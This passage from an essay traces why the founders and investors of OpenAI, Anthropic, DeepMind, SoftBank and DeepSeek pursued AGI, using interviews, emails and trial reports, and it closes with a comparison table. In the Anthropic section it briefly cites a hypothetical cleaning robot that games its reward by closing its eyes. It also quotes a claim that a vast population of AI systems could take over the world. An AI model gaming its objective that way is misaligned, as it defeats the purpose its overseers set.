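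Altman's interviews at the time support this reading. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes him as saying that AI should be freely available to everyone, and not belong to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Sharing the technology is a sensible way to counter a monopoly, but it does much less about machines that pursue the wrong goals, since giving everyone such a machine does not make the machines safer.

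In January 2016 someone sent Alexander's essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. He accepted that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He proposed becoming less open as AI got closer. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered "Yup" to the email.

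The founders therefore understood the objection within a few weeks of the launch. But they treated it as a question about when to stop publishing and did not ask whether they should build AGI at all.

Altman and Musk were already interested in AI, and *Superintelligence* probably added little to that interest. It seems to have given Altman most of his sense of danger and some of his urgency, and to have reinforced a fear Musk already had. Its most important contribution to OpenAI may have been the idea that the first superintelligence could determine the future. Altman and Musk combined that idea with a belief that AI was unstoppable and a distrust of Google. The distrust did not come from Bostrom, and their resulting plan was close to the race he had warned against.

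### Brockman's reading group

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, had been interested in machine intelligence for years before he encountered any of this literature. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded in 2026, he said he read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think when he was learning to program. Turing suggested building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments, instead of writing an intelligent program directly. Brockman loved the idea that a machine could understand things its programmer did not. He recalls on his blog that he wrote a chatbot that could talk convincingly about the weather, but gave up when he could find no way to make it do more.

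At Harvard he asked his professors about AI research, but they showed him hand-coded language rules, which were clearly not what Turing had meant. His interest revived after 2012, when he kept seeing news of deep learning on the technology sites he read. He asked the one person he knew in the field for introductions and found that many of his smartest college friends were already working in it.

By 2015 he was also thinking a lot about AI safety, and he ran a weekly reading group on it at Stripe, the payments company where he was chief technology officer. He remembers the group reading thought experiments that anyone could find online. That sounds like LessWrong, though he did not name it in the interview. He decided that the best use of his career would be helping AI go "slightly better than it would without me".

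Brockman got the idea from Turing, and deep learning convinced him it had become practical. The safety writings seem to have affected his choice of career, because they gave him a moral reason to work on AI at about the time he was ready to leave Stripe. But he had always wanted to start a company, and the field was exciting, so he might well have gone into AI without them. They may have had more influence on which project he joined. At a dinner in August 2015, he found that Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision of building safe AI", and he offered to help however he could.

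### Was the danger a sales pitch?

Perhaps the founders talked about danger because it helped them hire people and raise money. They certainly thought hard about recruitment. In December 2015, Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. Earlier, Altman had planned to delay a public letter on regulation until the laboratory had started, and expected more people to support the letter once it was published.

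But the founders made surprisingly little use of fear in the announcement itself. An early draft, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, calls the development of AGI one of the most important moments in our history. It mentions existential risk once, in brackets, next to job losses. In the opening paragraphs they exchanged in December, Musk and Altman promise to benefit humanity and admit that the pay is low, but do not mention extinction. These would be odd choices if the founders believed that fear would attract researchers.

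OpenAI seems to have offered researchers both a part in building AGI and a clear conscience. Some of those who joined could have earned much more elsewhere. Brockman reported in 2016 that Wojciech Zaremba had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. OpenAI first offered its founding team salaries of $175,000 plus some Y Combinator stock, and it added $100,000 the day after the launch. When DeepMind prepared counteroffers, Altman told Musk that the recruits were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Altman was the one recruiting them, but the pay gap suggests that his account was at least partly true.

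Fear may have worked better on Musk, the main donor. In a complaint filed in 2024, he alleged that Altman and his colleagues had deceived him by "preying on" his concern about the dangers of AI (Fortune, 2024). Musk gave the laboratory at least $38 million and had promised to cover any part of a planned $1 billion that other donors did not provide.

If the allegation is true, Altman was only pretending to be afraid, and his blog posts tell us little about what moved him. But Musk would still have paid for an AGI laboratory because he was afraid of AGI, so the case that warnings about AGI drew him in would be just as strong. Altman did publish his fears three months before he sent Musk the proposal. This suggests that he was sincere but doesn't prove it, because Musk's views on AI were already well known in Silicon Valley.

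Musk's own fear is harder to dismiss as a performance, because he expressed it privately and had no donor to impress. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if they won. He may have been trying to hurry his staff along.

It is less clear that Musk feared the technology more than he feared someone else owning it. In July 2017 Sutskever sent him a plan that included locking down an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Less than a week later, as Gregory points out, Musk urged American state governors to regulate AI before it was too late. That autumn, according to correspondence that OpenAI (2024) published, he demanded control of a proposed for-profit version of OpenAI and a majority of its shares. Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that they had started OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and said his terms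 would let him become the dictator. He left the board in 2018 and founded a for-profit competitor, xAI, in 2023.

These facts are compatible with sincere alarm. Someone who believes that AGI will be enormously powerful has reason both to fear it in other people's hands and to want it in his own.

The trial did not settle what had motivated either man. Altman testified that worry about who would control AGI was part of the reason for starting OpenAI, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk nobody has more to* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued Musk had sued too late, and that the jury sided with OpenAI in less than two hours. The jury did not need to decide what either man had feared in 2015 to reach that verdict.

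Altman's colleagues were unsure of his motives much earlier. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and that his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" According to Field, Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

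## Anthropic: Amodei's path from Kurzweil to safety research

Dario Amodei had read both Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky by about 2005, but he didn't take his first job in AI until nine years later. He left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2020. Since reading them didn't immediately lead him to work in AI, we have to look at what changed his mind at each later step.

### Kurzweil in college

In 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, recalls her brother Dario first becoming interested in AI in college, after reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The dates roughly fit, because the book came out in 2005 and he finished his physics degree in 2006. But she is his younger sister, recalling what he read some twenty years earlier, so her account needs supporting evidence.

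In 2023 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he had read Kurzweil's work "all the way back to 2005", along with some of Yudkowsky's. He didn't name a book, so he may have meant Kurzweil's earlier book. He also didn't say which of Yudkowsky's pieces he had read, so they could date from before or after Yudkowsky began warning people about AI risk.

Amodei also said that AI had seemed far away to him at the time, which is an odd reaction to Kurzweil, who was known for predicting when it would arrive. He seems to have found machine intelligence interesting without believing it was near, and he went into biology instead.

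### From salamanders to speech recognition

His father died in 2006 after a long illness. According to a 2025 profile in the newsletter Big Technology, this led Amodei to switch his graduate work from theoretical physics to biology. Within four years, a new treatment had raised the cure rate for the illness from about 50% to 95%. (Bloomberg Businessweek has the father dying when Amodei was a teenager, but Amodei was born in 1983, and Fortune (2025) also gives 2006.)

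At Princeton, Amodei studied salamander retinas, hoping to understand intelligence through the nervous system. He then moved to Stanford to study proteins in and around tumours. He later said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast, as NDTV reported, that he was "starting to despair that it was too complicated for humans to understand". He thought the work needed hundreds or thousands of researchers.

AlexNet, a neural network that beat older methods at recognising images in 2012, suggested where he might find them. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he said he had considered AI earlier but felt that it wasn't really working. Now it was working, and he thought that such networks might eventually do what thousands of biologists could not.

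Amodei considered founding a start-up, then leaned towards Google, and in November 2014 joined the Chinese search company Baidu. Andrew Ng, whose single-algorithm idea had encouraged Altman, had $100 million to spend on AI there. Amodei's task was to build the best speech recogniser he could. He tried the simplest experiments, such as adding layers to the network, training it for longer and giving it more data, and the results improved in a very regular way.

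Amodei at first assumed that this pattern was peculiar to speech. By 2017 he had also seen it in robotics and in the computer game Dota, and had come to believe that AI would keep improving as developers made it bigger. Kurzweil had not convinced him that AGI might be near, but he came close to believing it because of his own experiments.

### When the risk arguments appear

The earliest contemporaneous record connecting Amodei with AI risk dates from 27 October 2013, after AlexNet but a year before he joined Baidu. MIRI (2014) describes a meeting about MIRI's strategy between Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser and three "members of the effective altruism community". The three were Amodei, still a biophysics researcher; Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science.

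The transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2014) opens with Karnofsky explaining that the three visitors often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy was. So by 2013 Amodei knew the risk arguments well enough to criticise MIRI's response to them. He probably came to these discussions through GiveWell, which Daniela says he had followed since 2007 or 2008.

He did not mention this in his own account three years later. In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), he says that his interest in safety started with the failures of the systems he worked with. Speech recognisers did very well on American accents and terribly on others, and a Google photo system had labelled black people as gorillas. He added that he had known the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky "for a while" and found it thought-provoking.

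The two records are compatible if Amodei learned the arguments first and later found a way to work on them. I suspect he also had a reason to play down the earlier interest. In the interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said that machine learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about machines malevolently rising up against their creators. He wanted to persuade them that AI safety was ordinary engineering.

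That was the purpose of Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote while at Google. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong:

- Developers may give a machine the wrong goal. A cleaning robot that gets rewarded for seeing no dirt could simply close its eyes.
- The goal may be right but too expensive to check. The robot can't ask its owner about every object before throwing it away, so it has to guess.
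- The goal may be right and easy to check, but the machine may do damage while it is still learning, or meet conditions that its training did not cover.

Researchers could test all of these on existing systems, which Amodei thought they couldn't do with MIRI's abstract talk of utility functions. He also disagreed with MIRI about how likely AGI was to destroy humanity. He told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why it couldn't, but he didn't think this was the likely outcome. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm.

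Amodei did not take all his worries about AI from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. While at Baidu, he advised the funder Open Philanthropy, whose 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, credits him with a warning about AI that runs a country's military strategy. He thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks. The report notes that MIRI and Bostrom's institute had not focused on such dangers.

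Concern about risk seems to have influenced his next move more than it had his move to Baidu. In 2015 Musk invited him to the dinner that led to OpenAI, but Amodei felt unsure about the new organisation and chose Google. He joined OpenAI in July 2016, a month after the safety paper came out, and worked mainly on safety. He told Wiblin he joined for the talented researchers and because it was a good place to think about safety alongside ordinary AI research.

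### Leaving OpenAI

In July 2017, Amodei told the blogger jefftk that the risk from AGI depended on how fast progress was (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk 2017). Researchers would probably have time to learn how to give machines complicated goals if AGI needed many new discoveries, but they would have less time, and the risk would be much higher, if it needed only existing methods and a lot of scaling.

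He then spent three years showing how well scaling worked. OpenAI gave him more than half of its computing power to build GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. By his own reasoning, its success was alarming. Jack Clark, a colleague who later left with him, told Big Technology that Amodei had assumed the technology would work, and that anyone who assumes this "can't help but be concerned" about safety. If Clark is right, Amodei's fear grew with his confidence in the technology, and by then it depended little on further reading.

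Amodei and six colleagues left in December 2020. Speaking to the Future of Life Institute, Daniela called the new company a "focused research bet". The siblings' case for it went roughly as follows:

1. Scaling is central to the way AI will progress, perhaps all the way to AGI.
2. Larger models can gain abilities suddenly. A model with five billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) always failed to add three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got 70% or 80% of them right.
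3. Safety problems also change with size. Small models tend to contradict themselves if someone repeats a question, but larger ones can produce falsehoods that are harder to catch.
4. People who want to understand these problems therefore need large models to study.

Amodei said that the threat to humanity was "part of the motivation". But the argument is a better reason to have access to large models than to start a company. The founders already had access at OpenAI, so they needed some further reason to leave.

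Amodei and his group did not trust OpenAI's leaders. He told Big Technology that someone who works for an insincere person is "just contributing to something bad", however good the technical work. He had trained OpenAI's models but did not control when the company released them, whom it employed or how it presented itself. Clark recalled that the group spent half its time trying to convince other people of its views.

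Some people at OpenAI thought Amodei was using safety to take over the company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later accused him of believing that only Anthropic should build AI, which Amodei called "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Even if Amodei did want more control at OpenAI, this would be weak evidence that his concern for safety was insincere, since he thought the technology was dangerous and the people in charge were untrustworthy.

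### Who paid and who joined

Anthropic's $124 million round, led by Jaan Tallinn, is the clearest case of a warning about AI leading someone to fund an AGI company. Torres attributes Tallinn's alarm to Yudkowsky's posts. According to Open Philanthropy's report, GiveWell was talking to Tallinn in 2011, when it was looking into MIRI. He later co-founded two organisations concerned with threats to humanity, so he had worried about AI for about ten years before he backed Anthropic.

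Money for Anthropic was not easy to find in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told Bloomberg Businessweek that people had expected the company to fail to raise what it needed to scale. Tallinn might have invested in AI even if he had not cared about safety, as many technology investors have, but his concern gave him a reason to take the risk that most other investors lacked.

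Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, reportedly also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Big Technology describes him as one of several effective altruists who invested early. He is harder to classify than Tallinn because Amodei remembers him as both bullish on AI and interested in safety.

Schmidt also invested early and says he was betting on Amodei as a scientist. Amodei usually told investors that Anthropic could build leading models for a tenth of the cost, a pitch that would appeal even to those unfamiliar with AI-risk arguments. By mid-2025 he had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google. Tallinn's round and the FTX money make up about 3% of that total. Fear of AI helped Anthropic get started, but little of the money for its growth came from investors motivated by that fear.

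Many of the early staff came from effective altruism, but it is hard to separate their beliefs from their friendships as reasons for joining. The Amodeis were part of the movement's social circles, and Dario had shared a house in San Francisco with three of his future co-founders, including Daniela. In 2022 Daniela said that most of Anthropic's employees had worked together before. Some of them might have followed Dario even to a company with a different mission.

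Daniela's career is closer to the standard effective altruist story. She started by working on global poverty, felt she wasn't having enough impact, and joined the payments company Stripe. There she noticed how much influence a small number of people in technology could have, for good or ill, and concluded that this influence might be even greater in AI.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's best-known essays came out too late to explain why he founded Anthropic, but they show what he now tells people who might join or fund it.

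*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, is mostly about AI's potential benefits. In Bloomberg Businessweek's summary, AI could make scientific discovery ten times faster, cure most cancers and nearly all infectious diseases, and eventually double the human lifespan. Amodei is less confident about the future of work, and warns that people may have to fight to avoid an exploitative or dystopian result. Anthropic prints pocket-sized copies of the essay for its employees.

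Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, is mostly about the dangers of AI. His earlier essay had imagined AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would solve our problems. In the new one, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he asks what would happen if such a country, with 50 million inhabitants, appeared in about 2027. He answers, according to Fortune (2026), that it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He also expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

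The frightening essay still makes the full case for AGI as a prize, so either essay could make an ambitious engineer want to work at Anthropic. Amodei writes that if progress continues at its present rate, AI will surpass humans at essentially everything within a few years. Even his remedies for unemployment assume that AI succeeds. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, he suggests that companies might go on paying people they no longer need, "in a world with enormous total wealth".

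### Why he entered AI, and why he started a company

In 2017, Amodei told Wiblin "the basic reason to work on AI". He argued that human intelligence has produced all our technology, including medicine, sanitation and flight, but is relatively fixed. A machine that matched or exceeded it could eventually help to end disease and even war. I. J. Good made a similar argument in 1965. Amodei mentioned the dangers of AI second, and described working on them as another way for somebody in the field to make a difference.

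So he entered AI mainly for an optimist's reasons, but I would give Kurzweil only modest credit. Even if Amodei had never read *The Singularity Is Near*, his father's death, the complexity of proteins and the success of AlexNet would still have given him reasons to enter the field. The risk arguments may have contributed too, since he was meeting Yudkowsky a year before he joined Baidu. But he has not named them as a reason for that move, and a speech recognition team at a search company was an unlikely choice for someone motivated by AI risk.

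Concern about risk explains the founding of Anthropic much better. Amodei was running OpenAI's most important project with most of its computing power, and a researcher who wanted only to reach AGI quickly would have had little reason to give that up. He might have left over a quarrel about leadership anyway, as founders often do, but much of this quarrel was about how to handle a dangerous technology. Without the warnings about AI risk, he would probably have gone on building AGI at OpenAI.

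## Google, SoftBank and builders outside both traditions

Most founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had heard both the hopes and the warnings about AGI before they started their companies. We therefore can't learn from them what people do when they have heard only the hopes, or when neither matters much to them. Google and the Japanese investor SoftBank come closest to having heard only the hopes. The people to whom neither mattered much include Geoffrey Hinton, whose research the AGI companies depend on, and Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

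### Google's ideal search engine

Larry Page seems to have been persuaded by the singularity writers. Google, which he co-founded, supported Kurzweil's Singularity University and hired Kurzweil in 2012. When Page called Musk a speciesist for worrying that machines might replace us, he sounded as if he had read and agreed with Moravec.

But this is better evidence that Page liked these ideas than that they led him to pursue AGI. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, reports that Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin understood early on that Google's mission required them to solve fundamental problems in AI. Page has said that the ideal system would understand questions, anticipate them, and answer in conversational language. He was describing a very good search engine, but also more or less AGI, since a machine that could answer any question would have to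 understand nearly everything. Google could go a long way towards AGI just by improving its main product, and it had been doing that for over a decade when it hired Kurzweil.

The speciesist remark is also weak evidence because Page made it late at night at a party, in what *Book review* calls an inebriated argument. Even if Musk remembers it accurately, it shows what Page thought about machine successors once Google was already rich and working on AI, not why he first wanted AI.

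Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for half a billion dollars, is a clearer case of paying for AGI itself. Musk had bragged to Page about his own investment in DeepMind, which may have helped lead to the sale. If he really had invested only to keep an eye on AI, his investment may have drawn the attention of the buyer he least wanted to own the company.

Facebook offered more than Google, but by the same account, Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. If Hassabis judged him correctly, Zuckerberg was willing to outbid Google for an AGI company without believing that AGI was worth more than any other technology. DeepMind employed some of the best researchers in a field that was becoming useful, and that was reason enough for a company with a lot of cash to want it.

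### Son and the thirty-year bet

Masayoshi Son, who founded SoftBank, is a much better example of an investor whom the optimists might have influenced. In autumn 2016 he had just bought the British chip designer ARM and was raising a $100 billion investment fund with a Saudi partner. According to VentureBeat's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son is investing to make the Singularity happen*, he told reporters that "the biggest theme in my view is the Singularity", that he expected it within thirty years, and that $100 billion was "an interesting size of ammunition".

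He repeated this in Barcelona the following February, saying that within thirty years a single computer chip would have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had asked what anyone could conclude from learning that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455. Son also said that the growth in computing was "why I acquired ARM", a purchase The Japan Times (2017) puts at $32 billion. The Kurzweil Library's *Billionaire Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son plans to invest in singularity* (2017) quotes him as saying in the same speech, "I truly believe it's coming, that's why I'm in a hurry".

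Son was using the singularity writers' word, but he may not have got the idea from them. The VentureBeat reporter brought up Kurzweil and Vinge, and Son's quoted remarks mention neither. In 2010, SoftBank published a vision of the future with a calculation that went roughly like this:

1. Brain cells work by being on or off, as transistors do.
2. The human cerebrum has about 30 billion cells.
3. If the number of transistors on a chip keeps growing at its usual rate, it will pass 30 billion in 2018.

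Son's calculation leaves out the difficult part of Moravec's method. Moravec tried to estimate how much computing a piece of the nervous system does, whereas Son counted the cells and treated each one as a switch. Son said he had done the same calculation twenty years earlier. If he remembered correctly, that was in about 1990, two years after *Mind Children* and nine years before *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He could have borrowed it from Moravec, but anyone in the computer business could have thought of it.

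It is harder to know how far this belief determined what he bought. These statements all come from public speeches, press briefings and company documents, and in 2016 and 2017 he was raising money. There is some evidence that he said the same in private. Newsio's *SoftBank founder Son makes his biggest bet* (2025) reports that Alok Sama, a former SoftBank executive, recalls Son bringing up the singularity over wine on his porch, the first time he invited Sama to dinner at his home. It also reports that Son now expects AI 10,000 times smarter than humans within ten years.

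To buy ARM, Son sold his stakes in two game companies and some of his shares in the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which he said he had not wanted to do. But he had wanted ARM for more than a decade and saw an immediate market for its chips in connected household objects, so an investor who had never heard of the singularity could have made the same purchase. The $100 billion fund later put billions into the ride-hailing company Uber and the office-rental company WeWork, and belief in the singularity can't have had much to do with either choice.

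Son's later investments fit the belief better. By November 2026, SoftBank had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for roughly 13% of the company, according to *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026). In *CEO Message* (Son, 2026), Son tells shareholders that at 19 he planned to hand over the business in his sixties, but that he has extended the plan so he can spend his seventies "bringing ASI to life". ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is his preferred term, and he says it is exactly what SoftBank called a "brain computer" in 2010. Although he says he isn't pursuing money, he also sets a target of one quadrillion yen for the value of SoftBank's holdings in 2042.

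The optimists' ideas might have made Son invest more, or made him more willing to borrow to do it, but they are less likely to have determined whether he invested at all. By the time most of this money went in, ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and plenty of investors with no interest in the singularity also wanted to invest.

Risk writing seems to have had almost no effect on Son. Asked in 2016 whether the singularity could be dangerous, he compared it to fire and said that, used in the wrong way, it could be "super dangerous". Constantin (2026) reports in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be* that Son used the same two words in October 2026 about superintelligence in the wrong hands. Both times he worried that people would misuse the technology, whereas Bostrom mainly feared that nobody would be able to control it. Son's message to shareholders calls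 ASI "a tool, a colleague, and a partner", which is close to the view Vinge rejected in 1993.

Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI partly because they were afraid of AI, but Son could invest in it without sharing that fear.

### Hinton and the researchers who were not persuaded

AI researchers aimed for general machine intelligence before any of the singularity writers discussed so far forecast it. In 1955, ten years before Good's paper, three mathematicians and an IBM programmer proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

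They were badly wrong about the difficulty. As The New Yorker tells it, researchers responded to repeated failures by dividing the problem into pieces, such as vision and speech. A computer that can recognise objects can guide a forklift, even if it isn't intelligent. Most of the field stopped asking what would happen if it reached its original goal, leaving the question to outsiders like Bostrom and Kurzweil.

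The outsiders' ideas recruited few people when they reached the AI field. In 2009, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term consequences of their work. Most were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Some suspected that the meeting rested on "a perception of urgency" created largely by transhumanists. Bart Selman, who helped to organise the discussion, remembered the mood as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." These researchers were the people best qualified to build AGI, but after hearing both the claim that it was near and the warning about it, most returned to their work on vision and speech.

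Geoffrey Hinton had spent decades on neural networks, which most researchers had given up on. In 2012 he and two students built AlexNet, the image recogniser that helped convince Amodei that AI was finally working. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. The AlexNet paper should probably also count as writing that brought people into the AGI companies, though it contained no forecast of superintelligence and no warning about it.

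In 2015 Hinton, who worked for Google, gave the keynote speech at a Royal Society meeting in London. A New Yorker reporter overheard him talking to Bostrom afterwards. Hinton said that he didn't expect AI to match humans before 2070 and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research.

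Hinton replied that he could give the usual justifications, but his real reason was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The reporter thought this echoed Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists who built the first atomic bomb.

Hinton's answer is unusually good evidence because it didn't flatter him. Founders can benefit from saying they want to save humanity, but people are unlikely to admire a scientist for continuing work that he expects governments to abuse. He also continued his work despite rejecting two parts of the prize message. He thought AGI was at least 55 years away, and he doubted that it would be good for people.

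The remark explains only why Hinton continued late in his career, and he may have had other reasons for starting. But curiosity fits his earlier career at least as well, since someone who wanted quick results or money would probably have left neural networks during the years when they barely worked.

Hinton eventually changed his mind about the danger. Brown explains in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he left Google in May 2023 partly because of his age and partly because he had come to see the relationship between humans and digital intelligence differently. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview in The New Yorker, he calls himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". He began to worry after he had done the work, so worry can't be why he took it up.

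### Liang's ten thousand chips

Liang Wenfeng studied AI at Zhejiang University and in 2015 founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer. In May 2023, the month High-Flyer named its new AGI company DeepSeek, he gave a long interview, translated in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023). His stated reasons therefore date from the time of the decision, whereas Legg and the Amodeis were recalling events from about twenty years earlier.

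When the interviewer kept asking for a business plan, Liang replied, "If we have to find a commercial reason, we probably can't". He said that curiosity about the limits of AI drove the project. He wanted to test a conjecture that human thinking may essentially be weaving language in one's head. If that is right, a large enough language model might lead to human-like AGI. He compared High-Flyer's computers to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people who are eager to play.

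He named as influences AlexNet in 2012 and OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, which he thought showed that progress would need a lot of computing power. He credited neither Kurzweil nor Bostrom.

High-Flyer's spending supports this account. It had 100 graphics chips in 2015 and about 1,000 in 2019. It then spent a billion yuan on a cluster of about 10,000, which it began building in 2021, well before ChatGPT. A business partner told the Financial Times (quoted in Fortune, 2025) that when they first met, Liang was a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted 10,000 chips to train models himself. The partner and his colleagues did not take the idea seriously. Liang apparently couldn't explain his plan beyond saying that he wanted to build the cluster and that it would change the game.

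A more commercial explanation is that High-Flyer needed a new business. According to another article in Fortune (2025), the fund lost money after regulators cracked down on traders like it, and under further pressure it moved towards advanced AI, which the Chinese government favoured. This might well explain why Liang announced a separate company in April 2023, but it explains the earlier chip purchases less well. High-Flyer could have used some of the chips for trading, but Liang said that a few would have been enough for that.

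Patriotism may also have motivated Liang. In a second interview, from July 2024, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, he said that China had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions and could not remain a follower forever. He also said "our destination is AGI", and expected it in two, five or ten years. The translators point out that DeepSeek's mission statement leaves out safety, competition and the stakes for humanity, and mentions only unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity. Liang recruits on the same basis, because he thinks the best people want the hardest problems and AGI is one of them.

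DeepSeek therefore shows that someone can found a serious AGI company without either kind of writing in mind. But Liang is an imperfect comparison, because people who had read such writing influenced his work. Amodei led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, which Musk and Altman had founded partly out of fear, and in 2023 Liang planned to begin by replicating OpenAI's GPT-4. Without OpenAI, he would probably still have bought chips and experimented with them, since he had been doing so for years. It is much less certain that he would have bet on large language models, or done so by 2023.

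### Who supplied the research and the money

A large share of the research must have come from outside both traditions, though nobody can give a meaningful percentage. Neural networks survived because of people like Hinton, and companies then improved them because they were useful. By 2015 Google had bought seven robotics companies and several machine intelligence companies, and may have employed more deep learning PhDs than anyone else. IBM had committed more than a billion dollars to Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

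Bostrom himself explained why AI development would continue even without people predicting AGI. If someone improves Amazon's book-recommendation algorithm by one per cent, he told The New Yorker, "there is a lot of value there", and each improvement pays for the search for the next.

The imbalance is even larger in funding. Musk gave OpenAI at least $38 million, and fear of AGI was probably one of his main reasons. SoftBank has since invested about 1,700 times as much. Each dollar donated in 2016 mattered more than a dollar invested in 2026, because without the first donations there might have been no company for SoftBank to invest in. Still, investors who feared AGI could never have paid for the computers OpenAI now uses.

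The product companies lacked a reason to aim at generality before customers asked for it. Liang noticed this in China, where he said some cloud companies assembled enough hardware for large-scale training only in 2022, once makers of self-driving cars wanted to rent it. He thought big companies find it hard to do pure research because business demand drives them. Google had the researchers, the computers and founders who took AI seriously. But Page and Brin had stepped back from running it, and around 2017 Hassabis was at odds with its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who, on Mallaby's evidence, seemed rather short-sighted about what AI could do.

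OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Google had wanted to provide conversational answers since its early days, and was now hurrying to do so because a smaller company that took AGI more seriously had done so first.

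## Comparing the cases and separating the two effects

A text can give someone the idea of AGI, lead them into an AI career, move them to start or fund a company, or shape how they run one. Optimistic and cautionary texts seem to have had these effects in different proportions on the main founders and investors.

| Person | First influence | Later influence | Decision and date | Best evidence | Likely effects |
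|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Mathematical theory of prediction, by 1996; Kurzweil, about 1999 to 2001 | Yudkowsky's talk in 2000; the institute's warnings, by 2008 | Co-founded DeepMind, 2010 | Thesis, blog and talk from 2008 and 2009; later interviews | Kurzweil: career. Caution: how to run a company |
| Demis Hassabis | Chess, games, Banks's novels | Neuroscience; Legg, from 2009 | Co-founded DeepMind, 2010 | Career record; own recollections | Fiction: perhaps the idea. Caution: perhaps how to run a company, through Legg |
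| Peter Thiel | Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, about 2005 | DeepMind's founders, 2010 | Invested in DeepMind, 2010 | Donation records; Hassabis's recollections | Perhaps funding, but from an unclear mixture |
| Elon Musk | Hassabis's warning, 2012 | *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Co-founded OpenAI, 2015 | Tweets and emails from the time; a biography | Caution: funding and starting a company |
| Sam Altman | AI at Stanford; Andrew Ng's single-algorithm idea | *Superintelligence*, by February 2015 | Co-founded OpenAI, 2015 | Blog posts from 2014 and 2015; emails | Caution: starting a company |
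| Greg Brockman | Turing's 1950 paper | Deep learning, after 2012; a safety reading group, by 2015 | Co-founded OpenAI, 2015 | Own recollections | Turing: the idea. Caution: perhaps career |
| Dario Amodei | Kurzweil and some Yudkowsky, by about 2005 | AlexNet, 2012; risk arguments, by 2013 | Entered AI, 2014; left OpenAI to start Anthropic, 2020 | A 2013 transcript; interviews; sister's recollection | Kurzweil: the idea. Caution: starting a company |
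| Jaan Tallinn | Yudkowsky's posts, by about 2011 | Ten years of work on threats to humanity | Led Anthropic's $124 million round, 2021 | Torres's account; a funder's records | Caution: funding |
| Masayoshi Son | Own comparison of chips and brains, perhaps about 1990 | Talk of the singularity, by 2016 | Bought ARM, 2016; later backed OpenAI | Speeches; a colleague's recollection | Optimism: perhaps the size of the investments |
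| Liang Wenfeng | AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-3, 2020 | Founded DeepSeek, 2023 | Interview at the time; spending on chips | Neither, except through OpenAI's research |

### What recurs and what differs

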